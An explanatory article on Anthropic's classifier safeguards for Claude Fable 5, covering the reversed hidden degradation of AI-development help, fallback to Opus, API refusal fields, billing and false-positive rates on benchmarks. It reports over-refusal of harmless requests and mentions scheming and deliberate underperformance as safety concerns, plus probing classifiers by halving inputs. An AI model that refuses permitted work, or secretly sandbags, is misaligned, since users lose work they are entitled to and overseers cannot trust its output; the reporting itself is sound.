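Secrecy also prevents users from reporting mistakes, because they can't complain about a flag they never see. Anthropic's classifiers have often flagged harmless requests, and complaints have helped to improve them. Without complaints, Anthropic would have lost both information about mistakes and a reason to act on it. Timothy Lee of Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" on the Wednesday after the launch, and a visible safeguard switched him to Opus. By the time he published his article, Fable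 was answering the question normally. This doesn't prove that complaints led to the fix, but he wouldn't have known about the mistake if the safeguard had been silent.

For the same reason, outsiders could not have seen the safeguard expand. If Anthropic had widened a hidden limit from pretraining pipelines to, say, all fine-tuning, users would have noticed at most that Fable seemed worse. Outsiders also had only Anthropic's word for the traffic estimate and the claim of "very few false positives."

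Another objection comes from AI safety. Researchers in the field worry about scheming, in which a model appears to cooperate while secretly pursuing its own goal, and they test whether models deliberately underperform. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that users would find it hard to tell a model that underperforms deliberately from a silently degraded Fable. Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". The essay is more careful and places the fault with the company, since the model would be doing what its developer had arranged.

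Anthropic's system card examines the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other large AI developers. The safeguard was a deliberate and limited policy, not an instance of that risk, but Mowshowitz saw a tension between the two. A rival that caught Claude doing poor work would have had to ask whether the model was misaligned or Anthropic had intended it.

### Do all developers shape answers invisibly?

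Mowshowitz replied to the angriest critics that every AI company, including those that publish good open models, inhibits some questions and outputs in ways users cannot see. As evidence, he pointed to how reliably the models avoid sex and violence. He added that developers often don't know what their own training has inhibited. In his view, everyone already accepts some invisible shaping, and the argument is only about how much.

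He is right that the practice is common, and that such inhibitions depend on the request, much as the hidden safeguard did. But the hidden safeguard was harder for users to notice. A reader can tell that a love scene is tame and ask for another or go elsewhere, whereas a user may need days to discover that a training script is slower than it should be. The developer's intent matters too. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* objects to a model that sabotages its own performance "on purpose" when a prompt might compete with Anthropic. That description is harsher than Anthropic's, but it fits the safeguard's purpose, which was to make the help less useful. An inhibition that a developer introduces by accident may do as much damage, but it does not give users a reason to distrust the developer's motives.

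Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to remove people from Fable, ban their accounts, admit only approved users or find some new method. He did not intend the reply to defend the hidden safeguard.

### The apology and its reception

Anthropic conceded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and that users should be able to see which safeguards are in place, and why. It said it should have given visibility more weight relative to speed and precision, but it did not concede that its premises were false.

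Anthropic said that making the safeguard visible would mean a period with more false positives, which it promised to keep as short as possible. It explained the increase in two slightly different ways. In its post for developers, it blamed the visibility itself. In the statement that Goldman received, it said it was refining the classifiers "to respond to new threats", so someone who read only that version could miss that the extra false positives resulted from the notice. Anthropic still warns developers in its guide to refusals that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the category. For cybersecurity, at least, it reported in September that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

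Mowshowitz gave Anthropic's reversal an A+ because it came quickly and the company had not first defended the mistake in public. He gave the explanation a B-. He believed it stated the company's real reasons, but he wanted Anthropic to take more responsibility for the error and say how it had happened.

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, had been among the harshest critics. Engadget quoted him calling the secret degradation "shockingly hostile", and he told his followers that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a pretext for monopoly. After the reversal, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he still thought Anthropic should have known better, but he credited it with doing the right thing quickly once it saw how much people cared. In a note he added to his Interconnects essay on 11 June, Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did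 not fully address the broken trust.

The apology also left out two things that matter for that trust. Anthropic did not explain why its launch post listed the other three restricted areas but not this one, an omission that *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* called quite misleading. It also did not offer to notify the customers whose answers it had already weakened, although it keeps Fable's traffic for 30 days and could presumably have found many of them.

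## What people using the Claude apps see after a switch to Opus 4.8

Since Anthropic gave up the hidden safeguard, people using a Claude app see much the same thing whichever classifier acted. They get a short message about the switch and an answer labeled with Opus's name.

### One flagged request

Suppose that in July 2026 an engineer opens Claude in a web browser, chooses Fable 5 and asks how to split a training run across several hundred chips. Distributed training is one of Anthropic's own examples of frontier LLM development, so a flag is likely. According to the help page that Anthropic keeps for such cases, this is what happens next:

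1. Fable's classifiers check the request, as they check every request, and flag it.
2. Claude runs the request again on an Opus model in the same conversation, so the engineer does not have to retype it.
3. The app displays a notice explaining that the model has switched.
4. The app labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.

In June the substitute was always Opus 4.8, according to the help page wording that the analyst firm Constellation Research copied at the time.

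The full text of one such notice appears in a Reddit complaint, which the security firm OffSeq copied on 11 June in *Fable 5 is unusable at this point*. The notice almost certainly comes from Claude Code, because it mentions the command /feedback. It begins, "This model has measures that flagged something in this session." Anthropic then reassures the user that this sometimes happens in "safe, normal conversations" and that the measures let it offer "Mythos-level capability in other areas sooner". The words "Switched to Opus 4.8" follow, with the feedback command and a link to the help page. The poster had been doing software security research and wrote that Fable handed every one of their questions over to Opus 4.8.

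After the switch, the model picker, the menu where users choose a model, stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation, so if the engineer then asks for a birthday poem, Opus writes it. The engineer can return to Fable at any time, but the question about the training run is still part of the conversation and may trigger another switch. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before trying again.

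Some users found the switch tiresome. One replied to *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the announcement from Anthropic's developer account, ClaudeDevs. The user wrote that anyone who wanted an answer from Opus would have asked Opus, and complained of now having to stop the answer, go back to the model picker, select Fable and retry.

People who feel that way could already turn off automatic switching, which is on by default, under "Capabilities" in the app's settings or in Claude Code's configuration menu. With switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and retry on Fable or manually send it unchanged to a less capable model. This suits someone who is comparing models and does not want Opus's work mixed in with Fable's. It works much less well for long unattended jobs, since a developer who leaves Claude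 Code running overnight may return to find that the conversation paused hours earlier.

A classifier can also act after Fable has begun to write. Under Anthropic's billing rules, the customer then pays Fable's rates for the text Fable produced and Opus's rates for the Opus answer. Anthropic promises a label with "the model that answered", but does not explain on the help page what the label shows when both models wrote part of the answer.

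### Flags on text the user did not type

Fable's classifiers check everything the model reads. Anthropic says this includes memory (notes Claude keeps from earlier conversations), content from connected services, web search results and files, as well as the latest message. An investor who uploads a drug company's annual report and asks only for the sales figures could be switched to Opus because of a few pages on toxicology.

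This makes the advice to edit the message less useful than it sounds. If the trigger is in a file or a search result, rephrasing the question won't remove it. Removing the file would probably work, but the investor would first have to suspect that the file was the cause.

The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report by Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. Claude Code switched from Fable to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of nearly every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". Famulare reported that no code, file or tool output was involved. A disease modeler's notes stored in memory could easily contain words that set off a biology classifier, but this is a guess, since the quoted passage does not mention memory. A malfunction would explain the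 case just as well.

Famulare also called the switch "silent", which is hard to reconcile with the notice that the Reddit user saw that same week in what seems to be the same tool. Perhaps the notice failed to appear, or he meant that the switch came without an explanation. He was describing the launch version, before anyone had much experience with the notices.

### Claude Code, other interfaces and other companies' apps

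Anthropic promised that users would see every switch, but the result differs between interfaces. The revised system card mentions "some Claude interfaces" besides the apps and the API, without naming them. In those interfaces, the switch is automatic and nobody can turn it off. Each switch produces a session event, a record that software can read.

A session event is a weaker promise than a notice, because users see it only if the interface displays it. But Anthropic writes on its current help page that automatic switching works the same way in all the Claude products it lists, from the chat apps to Claude Code and Claude for Microsoft 365, and it gives the same instructions for turning switching off in each. Anthropic may have dropped the fixed arrangement since June, or the arrangement may still apply to interfaces missing from the list.

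For a large job, Claude Code can divide the work among sub-agents, separate runs of the model that each take one part. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that when a classifier stops one sub-agent, only that sub-agent moves to Opus, while the rest of the session continues on Fable 5. This limits the damage from a mistaken flag. But if a developer asks for a review of a large program and the sub-agent looking for security holes moves to Opus, the weaker model does the part of the review where a missed flaw could matter most. A single model name at the end of the review could not show which model did which part.

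In other companies' apps, whether users can see a switch depends on the developer. In a forum thread about Cursor, a code editor that offers Fable among its models, titled *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a user suspected that some runs had gone to Opus but could find no sign of it in the editor. A reply on Cursor's behalf confirmed that there was none. The editor still labeled these requests as Fable 5, and only the usage and billing breakdown showed that Opus had done some of the work.

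The person replying said the switch was Anthropic's decision, not Cursor's. That is at most half right if Cursor reaches Fable through the API, as outside developers normally do. Bricken and colleagues explain that Anthropic decides which requests to block, but the developer has to turn on fallback, and the response then includes the name of the model that answered. Cursor could have displayed that name. The person replying did log a request for an indicator and noted that other users had asked for one. Until an editor like Cursor has an indicator, its users are in much the same position as Fable's users were on 9 June, although they can check the bill.

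### What Anthropic leaves out of the notice

The notice in the Reddit complaint uses the phrase "Something in this session" without specifying the restricted area or the words, file or search result that set off the classifier.

In its June apology, Anthropic said users should know why a safeguard is in place. The notice gives a general reason for having filters, but doesn't explain why this switch happened. On its help page, Anthropic asks users to write in if a blocked request seems unrelated to the restricted areas listed there, so users have to guess which area, if any, was involved.

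The risk of probing is a good reason to keep the exact trigger secret, but it hardly justifies withholding the name of the restricted area. Anthropic already names the area in most API refusals, and large-scale probing is easiest through the API. Naming it in the apps would help ordinary users rephrase their requests. For example, a biologist training a small model on protein data might set off either the biology classifier or the one for frontier LLM development, and each would call for a very different rewording.

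### Opus 5 joins Opus 4.8

Opus 4.8 is no longer the only substitute. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes biology requests as falling back to Opus 5, a newer model, while cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. The same split applies to the current Fable model in most Claude apps, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Anthropic said in the system card that flagged requests in its apps would go to the most recent Opus model, but it has evidently dropped that rule. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* suggests that it did so because the newer Opus models are capable enough to need fallbacks themselves. Opus 5 may pass requests for exploits or penetration testing to Opus 4.8, so there would be little point in sending Opus 5 the cybersecurity requests flagged in Fable 5. In biology, Anthropic judges Opus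 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that worry the company most, and lets Opus 5 answer under safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is stronger in biology and has classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

This is where the apps send a flagged request, according to Anthropic's help pages:

| Model the user chose | Cybersecurity | Biology | Frontier LLM development |
|---|---|---|---|
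| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model, not specified |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch | No switch |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |

Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning are an exception. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic blocks them and no other model answers. A request for Claude to repeat its reasoning word for word may be blocked, but a question such as "why did you do that?" won't be.

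Anthropic describes the notice for Opus 5 and 5.5 in almost the same words as for Fable, with the same label, picker behavior and setting. It adds that "All fallbacks are transparent", and explains that this means a notice and a label. As with Fable, it does not promise to name the restricted area.

The new division gives users a clue about the cause of a switch, probably by accident. A switch from Fable 5 to Opus 5 most likely comes from the biology classifier, and a switch to Opus 4.8 from the cybersecurity classifier. The clue is less useful to users of Opus 5.5, because a switch to Opus 5 could be due to biology or frontier LLM development. It also helps only people who have read the help page closely enough to know which model serves which area.

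### Contesting a flag

The ways to report a mistaken flag depend on the product. ClaudeDevs gave these instructions in June:

- in Claude Code, run the command /feedback
- in the Claude app or Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, click thumbs-down on the fallback
- for API requests, file the safeguard appeal form.

On its current help pages, Anthropic also points users to "Send feedback" and says that these reports help it narrow the classifiers. It does not promise a reply or a decision on the individual request, and clicking thumbs-down does not replace the answer from Opus.

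It is hard to see how a developer would use the appeal form to contest a single flag, though it sounds like the stronger remedy. Anthropic's explanation for developers linked to the page *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, which currently deals with banned accounts. Users have to log in with the banned account to reach the form. People who think they received a warning by mistake should send an email, and members of an organization that Anthropic has put on hold can request a review. The page has no instructions for a customer in good standing who wants to contest one refused request, and it warns of slow replies. In its developer guide, Anthropic tells customers to contact support with the request's ID number, but only for refusals over the model's private reasoning that persist after rewording.

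People whose work keeps setting off the classifiers can apply for standing permission instead. The Cyber Verification Program is for security professionals, and the Life Sciences Verification Program is for research organizations. Neither program switches off Fable's filters. Anthropic's list of models for advanced cybersecurity work includes Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but not Fable. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*, participants in the cybersecurity program must generally let the company retain their data to monitor for misuse, though some organizations are exempt.

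Anthropic's help pages mention no such program for people who build or study language models, the group whose complaints led to the visible notice. Nathan Lambert's proposed vetting program would cover them.

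## What developers are told when the API refuses a request

Fallback is on by default in the Claude apps, but on the API a developer has to ask for it in every request or get a refusal. Bricken and colleagues warned developers on launch day that no account-wide setting turns it on. Retry buttons and "regenerate" features often build their own requests, so a developer can easily set up fallback for the main chat window and forget to add it to those features.

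### What a refusal contains

This is a shortened version of the sample refusal in Anthropic's developer guide:

```json
{
  "model": "claude-fable-5",
  "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "stop_details": {
    "category": "cyber",
    "explanation": "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm."
  },
  "content": [],
  "usage": { "input_tokens": 412, "output_tokens": 0 }
}
```

The fields work as follows:

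- `model` holds the name of the model that produced the response.
- `stop_reason` records why the model stopped writing. Every successful response has this field, according to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*. Its value is "end_turn" when the model has finished its answer and "max_tokens" when the answer reached the length limit.
- `stop_details` is filled in only for refusals.
- `category` holds the label of the restricted area.
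- `explanation` is a sentence for people to read.
- `content` is where the answer would be. If a classifier acts after Fable has begun to write, the field can hold a fragment, which Anthropic tells developers to throw away.
- `usage` counts tokens, the pieces of words in which Anthropic measures and bills text.

Software can easily miss a refusal because Anthropic sends it with status code 200, which web services use to report success. Codes from 400 upward mean that something went wrong, so a program that watches only for those treats a refusal as an ordinary answer. The blogger cozypet, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described an AI agent that gets a refusal at step 214 of a long job and carries on as if the step had succeeded. Batches, in which a developer submits many requests for processing together, have the same problem because Anthropic marks refused items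 as "succeeded".

The success code helps avoid futile retries, though. Many programs resend a request after an error, and Anthropic warns that retrying on the same model usually leads to another refusal. It advises developers to log every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, and to set up an alert for when the two counts diverge. If a program logs 200 refusals and 190 fallback answers in a day, ten requests went unanswered.

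The stop reason "refusal" can mean that a classifier acted or that Fable itself declined the request for other policy reasons. Bricken and colleagues point developers to the category to find out which classifier, if any, was responsible.

### When each reason appeared

On 10 June, Anthropic promised that flagged API requests would return a reason. API refusals for cybersecurity and biology already included one.

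Earlier refusals were less informative. An older guide from Anthropic, written with Claude Opus 4.1 as the sample model, contains code that searches a reply for a refusal and then resets the conversation, without looking for a reason. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the company publicly documented the category and the explanation on 28 May 2026, twelve days before it released Fable. The stated purpose was to let applications "route different classes of refusal to the right next step". Anthropic then added categories one at a time:

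| Date of the document | Categories listed |
|---|---|
| 28 May 2026 | "cyber", "bio" |
| 9 June 2026 | "cyber", "bio", "reasoning_extraction" |
| 16 June 2026 | "cyber", "bio", "reasoning_extraction", "frontier_llm" |
| 24 November 2026 | "cyber", "bio", "reasoning_extraction", "frontier_llm", "general_harms" |

The label "reasoning_extraction" covers attempts to make the model write out its private reasoning. The label "general_harms" is for parts of Anthropic's usage policy that the other four labels don't cover.

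The June change therefore extended to AI development the kind of reason that developers already got for cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic seems to have created the new label before it announced the change. PulseAugur's *Anthropic updates Claude Code with enhanced background sessions and bug fixes*, an aggregator page that copies software release feeds, includes an entry dated 9 June for version 0.109.1 of Anthropic's Python library. Under "Bug Fixes", the entry lists the addition of a "frontier_llm" refusal category. This doesn't prove that the API returned the label that day. Anthropic may have had a visible version in reserve, or may have needed the label for some internal purpose. Either way, some of the work was done a day before the apology, which helps explain how the company changed course so fast.

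Developers who relied on the release notes would not have heard about the new category in June. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), a mid-June copy of the notes, has no entry for it. In the later edition, "frontier_llm" first appears on 24 September, in an announcement that Anthropic would start charging for such refusals. The company had publicized the June change on X and in the system card, so the omission looks like an oversight.

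### Naming a substitute in advance

Server-side fallback, which is still in beta, works like this:

1. The program sends its request to Fable and adds a `fallbacks` list with the name of a substitute, such as Opus 4.8. The list can hold up to three models. The program also has to send a beta header, a line that switches on a feature still in testing.
2. If Fable's classifiers decline the request, Anthropic runs it on the first model in the list. If that model declines too, the next one gets its turn.
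3. The program receives a single response, and the `model` field holds the name of the model that answered. A request to Fable can therefore come back marked "claude-opus-4-8".
4. Inside the answer, a fallback block marks the point where one model took over from another and identifies both.
5. A list called `usage.iterations` records every attempt, with the model and its token counts. Fable's declined attempt appears as "message" and the Opus answer as "fallback_message".

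If every model declines, the program gets the last model's refusal.

Only a classifier's decision triggers the retry. When Fable is overloaded, the developer gets an ordinary error. When Opus is overloaded or the developer has used up their Opus allowance, Anthropic returns Fable's refusal, with a field suggesting a model to try directly. Anthropic also said in June that a developer with a fallback in place would still get the refusal if Fable had run a web search or executed code on Anthropic's servers before the classifier acted.

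When a program streams an answer, showing it as the model writes it, the answer can contain text by two models. If a classifier stops Fable partway through, Fable's text stays on the screen and Opus continues from there. The start of the stream lists Fable as the model, so a program that checks the model's name only there will attribute the whole answer to Fable. If the program doesn't stream the answer, Anthropic discards Fable's partial text and Opus starts over.

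Anthropic has given conflicting descriptions of what happens when a classifier acts before a streamed answer begins. In the guide of 9 June, Bricken and colleagues called the retry "invisible" and wrote that no fallback event marked it. By 16 June, Anthropic was telling developers that such a stream names the substitute model at the start and opens with a fallback block. Perhaps the company changed the behavior that week, or perhaps the first description was wrong. Even under the first description, a developer could have found the switch in `usage.iterations`, which Bricken and colleagues recommended as the reliable check in every case.

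Anthropic has since made two additions. In the June version, the fallback block identified the original and replacement models but not the cause of the switch. This is presumably the gap that Anthropic promised to close within days in the post Willison reproduced. The 16 June guide still omitted the reasons, but this hardly mattered because Fable was offline by then. By November the block had a `trigger` field that records the refusal category.

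The second addition, on 24 July, lets a developer write "default" instead of naming a substitute, and Anthropic then chooses one according to the refusal category. The developer no longer has to update the list whenever the recommendations change, but Anthropic does not publish the routing for each model, so the developer can only find out which model was chosen from the response. "Default" also has no effect for categories without a recommended substitute, such as "reasoning_extraction". A company that has tested its product with Opus 4.8 and wants predictable behavior would do better to name that model.

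### Sticky routing

For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic keeps a record of which model answered and sends later requests in the same conversation straight to that model, provided they include a `fallbacks` setting. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. The company says it reduces cost, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and Fable would probably decline again on every turn.

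Suppose a student asks a tutoring app about a toxin and then, in the same conversation, asks for help with an essay on Jane Austen. Fable's classifiers decline the first question, so Opus answers it. Opus will normally answer the second question too, even though nothing about Jane Austen is restricted.

The second response has no fallback block because no model declined anything on that turn. If the app shows a notice whenever a fallback block appears, the student will see it beside the first answer but not the second, even though Opus wrote both. To catch the second case, the developer has to check the `model` field or look for a "fallback_message" entry in `usage.iterations`. In June, sticky routing applied only to non-streaming responses. It now covers streaming too, so more developers need the extra check.

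Anthropic writes that it stores the model's name and a fingerprint of the conversation for this purpose, but not the messages. It describes the routing as "best-effort", so the API may try Fable again at any time.

A program that records the model it requested instead of the model that answered will have wrong records when the two differ. Bricken and colleagues listed this among the common mistakes on launch day. It may also explain the wrong labels in Cursor.

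### Retrying from the developer's own program

In June, server-side fallback was unavailable on Amazon Bedrock, Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, which are other companies' cloud services that offer Claude. It still does not work for batches. Where it is unavailable, developers have to use client-side fallback, in which their own program detects the refusal and sends the request to another model.

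Anthropic's software libraries include middleware, ready-made code that checks each response for a refusal, tries the developer's chosen substitute models in order and adds the same fallback blocks that Anthropic's servers would add. It also keeps later turns on the model that accepted the request. In June, if every model refused, the middleware returned Fable's original refusal. It now returns the last model's refusal, so a developer who wants to know why Fable refused may have to record that separately.

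Switching models would normally make a long conversation more expensive. Anthropic can store the processed form of a conversation in a prompt cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess it on every turn, but each model has its own cache. Writing text to the cache costs at least 1.25 times the normal input price, while reading it back usually costs a tenth of the normal price. When a conversation moves from Fable to Opus, Opus's cache is empty, so the developer has to pay to write the conversation to a cache again.

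To make up for this, Anthropic gives a fallback credit. At Opus 4.8's base price of $5 per million input tokens, writing a 100,000-token conversation to the cache would cost about 63 cents. With the credit, the developer pays only the cache-reading price of 5 cents. Server-side fallback and the middleware apply the credit automatically, but a developer who writes the retry by hand must return a one-time code that came with the refusal. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, the code expires after five minutes, and the instructions, messages and tools in the retry must match the refused request exactly, so a developer who removes the passage that probably caused the flag loses the credit.

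### How much the explanation explains

The category gives a developer only the subject of the flag, and Anthropic doesn't identify the passage that triggered the classifier. That omission matters a great deal when an agent sends 100,000 tokens of code, documents and earlier conversation, though it hardly matters for a one-line question.

The written explanation adds little to the category label. In Anthropic's current sample, it amounts to saying that a "cyber" request could enable cyber harm. AWS's page for Bedrock customers, *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, gives a more formal explanation for the same category, that the request "triggered restrictions on violative cyber content". Bricken and colleagues had published much the same sentence at launch. Anthropic warns that the wording may change and that programs should display it, not search it for particular phrases. That is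 reasonable advice, since the category exists for programs to read. But developers can't rely on future explanations being as clear as the present one, or expect to learn anything from small differences in wording.

Developers get no explanation when a refusal doesn't fit a named category. Anthropic leaves both fields empty in these cases and calls this "a normal, permanent value, not a placeholder". The fifth category, "general_harms", may have made such cases rarer. In June, batch results could also lack the whole `stop_details` object, so a developer might have found some requests in a batch refused without a stated reason. Anthropic has since fixed this. Taken literally, the promise that "any flagged requests" would return a reason was too broad, although it holds for frontier LLM development, which has its own category.

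The only reason Anthropic gives for that category in the guide is that its commercial terms restrict help with competing AI models. It doesn't mention the safety concern in the system card passage that Interconnects quoted. An academic who trains small models and sells nothing could reasonably conclude that the restriction doesn't apply to them, and then be puzzled by a refusal.

The guide is much more useful on "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic lists the usual causes, such as a prompt that tells the model to fill in a scratchpad before answering, or a data format with a field named "reasoning". It tells developers where to look for such wording, including in tool descriptions, and suggests asking for a short explanation of the answer instead. A developer can fix many of these refusals in a few minutes without knowing which words triggered the classifier. The guide contains no such advice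 for "frontier_llm", and developers who dispute a flag have only the appeal form and the other channels described earlier. Anthropic could write similar advice for machine-learning work, for instance by describing the kinds of harmless training code that often trigger refusals. That would also help people who want to evade the classifier, and Anthropic may think this risk is greater for machine-learning work.

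### What a refusal costs

On 2 June Anthropic stopped charging for refusals that arrive before the model has written anything, and it kept that rule when it launched Fable a week later. On 24 September it resumed charging for these refusals in three categories: "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction". Refusals for "cyber" and "general_harms", and those without a category, are still free if they arrive before any output.

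At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused request of 100,000 tokens costs the developer $1 and returns an empty answer. If the program then falls back to Opus 4.8, the same text costs another 50 cents, plus the charge for Opus's output. The input then costs $1.50 in total, three times the price of sending it straight to Opus. In June, the input would have cost 50 cents. These figures assume that none of the text was cached. If all of it was already in Fable's cache, the refusal would cost about 10 cents.

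Developers have always been charged for refusals that arrive partway through an answer, whatever the category. If Fable reads 100,000 tokens and writes 2,000 before stopping, the bill is $1.10, of which 10 cents is for the output at $50 per million tokens. Anthropic tells developers to discard that output unless a fallback model continues from it.

Anthropic now also counts a request refused before any output against the developer's rate limits, which it did not do in June. These limits cap how much a customer can send in a given time.

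Anthropic charges for refusals to deter probing, but only in the three categories where it measures few false positives. Its developer guide refers to low "volumes" of false positives, while its help page refers to the lowest false positive "rates". The two can differ. If few customers work in biology, there may be few mistaken refusals overall even though a particular biologist runs into them every day, and that biologist would now pay for them.

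The charge is also an uneven deterrent because it depends on the length of a request rather than how suspicious it is. Someone who probes the classifier with 500-token questions pays half a cent per refusal, so 10,000 refused attempts cost $50. That would not stop a well-funded company or a state. Attacks that rely on very long prompts would cost far more, but long prompts are also normal for legitimate programming agents, which resend the whole conversation on every turn. Sticky routing protects some customers who run these agents, because a conversation that has moved to Opus usually doesn't incur another refusal on later turns.

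The charge also makes it more expensive to find out what caused a flag. Suppose one paragraph in a 100,000-token document set off the biology classifier. The developer could send half of the document, see whether Fable declines it, and keep halving the part that contains the problem. In the best case, these tests add up to less than 100,000 tokens, or just under another dollar of input. A developer who does this may also look much like an attacker to Anthropic, since both send a series of slightly different requests to see which ones the classifier lets through.

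## How often harmless requests are switched or refused

At launch, Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It added that its early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. The estimate includes correct flags as well as mistakes, and it counts sessions rather than individual requests, so it doesn't measure how often the classifiers flag harmless requests.

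### What the 5% figure counts

The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a classifier flags. To calculate it, someone has to judge which requests were harmless, and Anthropic's published figures for Fable do not include a count of harmless requests. An invented example helps distinguish this rate from three other figures.

Suppose people send Fable a million requests, in 50,000 sessions of 20 requests each, and 5% of the sessions contain a switch. If every request has the same independent chance of triggering a flag, that chance is 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26%. Suppose also that 600 of the million requests are harmful and the classifiers catch 560 of them.

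| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions with a switch | 2,500 of 50,000 sessions | 5% |
| Share of requests flagged | 2,560 of 1,000,000 requests | 0.26% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 2,000 of 2,560 flags | 78% |
| False positive rate | 2,000 of 999,400 harmless requests | 0.2% |

Only the 5% figure comes from Anthropic. In this example, the classifiers wrongly flag 0.2% of harmless requests, yet 78% of flags are mistakes because so few requests are harmful. A company citing the first figure and an angry user citing the second would both be correct.

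The length of a session also matters, as cozypet hinted by pointing out that Anthropic had chosen the word "session" instead of "request". A programming agent may send 200 requests in one job, as many as ten of the short sessions above. With the same classifiers, the chance of at least one switch during that job would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, compared with 5% for a short session.

Real requests are not independent, because flags cluster by subject. A toxicologist might see a switch in every session, while a novelist might never see one. If 5% of users always triggered the classifiers and the rest never did, the average would still be 5%, but a novelist in the other 95% could run a 200-request job without interruption. The 40% figure is a reasonable warning for people whose work regularly touches security or biology, but it is too high for most others.

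The 5% figure also left out the hidden safeguard on frontier LLM development, which did not use fallback at launch. The figure is unrelated to the "very low rates of over-refusal" in the summary of Anthropic's system card, which describe how often the model itself declines harmless prompts in areas such as user wellbeing, before any of the new classifiers act.

### Fallback rates on benchmarks

Benchmarks give a better idea of how often harmless requests are flagged. Their tasks are exercises rather than attacks, so nearly every flag is a mistake.

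Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 programming tasks that a model carries out at a command line. When Anthropic ran Fable on them, a classifier stopped it in 20.9% of trials and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the trial. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. The safeguards therefore lowered Fable's score by 3.7 points, which is most of the 5.3-point lead that Mythos 5, the unrestricted model, had over Opus.

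That loss is larger than expected from the fallback rate alone. If Opus had taken over a random fifth of the trials and done as well as usual, the combined score would have been about 86.9%. The classifiers may tend to flag the tasks where Mythos 5 has its largest lead, or Opus may do worse when it takes over half-finished work. Some of the difference may also be chance.

Other programming work hardly suffered. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software projects, Fable scored 80% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%.

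*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, includes a chart showing a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench. In this test, a model gets a compiled program and its documentation, and has to write code that behaves the same way. The programs come from open-source projects, including the database SQLite, so anyone can already download the original code. Anthropic published no separate Fable score for the test because its cybersecurity classifiers block the rebuilding of compiled programs.

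The ProgramBench flags are all false positives in the ordinary sense, because rebuilding SQLite harms nobody. But Anthropic wrote in August that a false positive occurs when a classifier fires on "out-of-scope" content. The company meant to block this kind of work, so none of the flags would count under that definition.

Outside testers found lower rates on most other work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable before its release. It recorded fallbacks in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions, and only 2% on office work.

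| Test | Kind of work | Fallbacks or refusals | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | Rebuilding compiled programs | 100% | *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% of tasks | *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line programming | 20.9% of trials | Anthropic |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 9% of tasks | Artificial Analysis |
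| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 9% of questions | Artificial Analysis |
| GDPval-AA | Office work | 2% of tasks | Artificial Analysis |

These rates are consistent with Anthropic's average, because testers favor hard science and programming, while much everyday chatbot use is closer to the office work in the last row. But they show that the average is a poor predictor of how often a particular customer's harmless requests will be switched or refused.

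### Scoring a mixture of two models

When a tester asks Fable a question and Opus answers, the tester has to decide which model's score the answer counts toward. Testers handled this in different ways.

Artificial Analysis counted the Opus answers as part of Fable's result. Fable came first on the company's index with 64.9 and scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, more than seven points ahead of Opus 4.8. A blended score like this describes what customers get with fallback switched on.

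Vals AI, another testing company, also used Opus 4.8 as a substitute after Fable refused many requests, especially on biology and cybersecurity. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable's score on the company's overall index fell slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank fell from second to 94th.

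Fable lost 37.6 points on GPQA Diamond because Vals AI stopped counting correct answers from Opus, so Fable must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. The lower score reflects quite accurately what developers get if they send science questions through the API without a fallback, but it is almost no guide to how much science the model knows.

Agents' Last Exam separated the tasks that Fable finished alone from those Opus helped with. On the tasks it finished alone, Fable passed 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. When the tasks Opus helped with were included, Fable passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. This method comes closest to measuring Fable's own work, but only on tasks that the classifiers let through. Separating the tasks took some effort because Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer.

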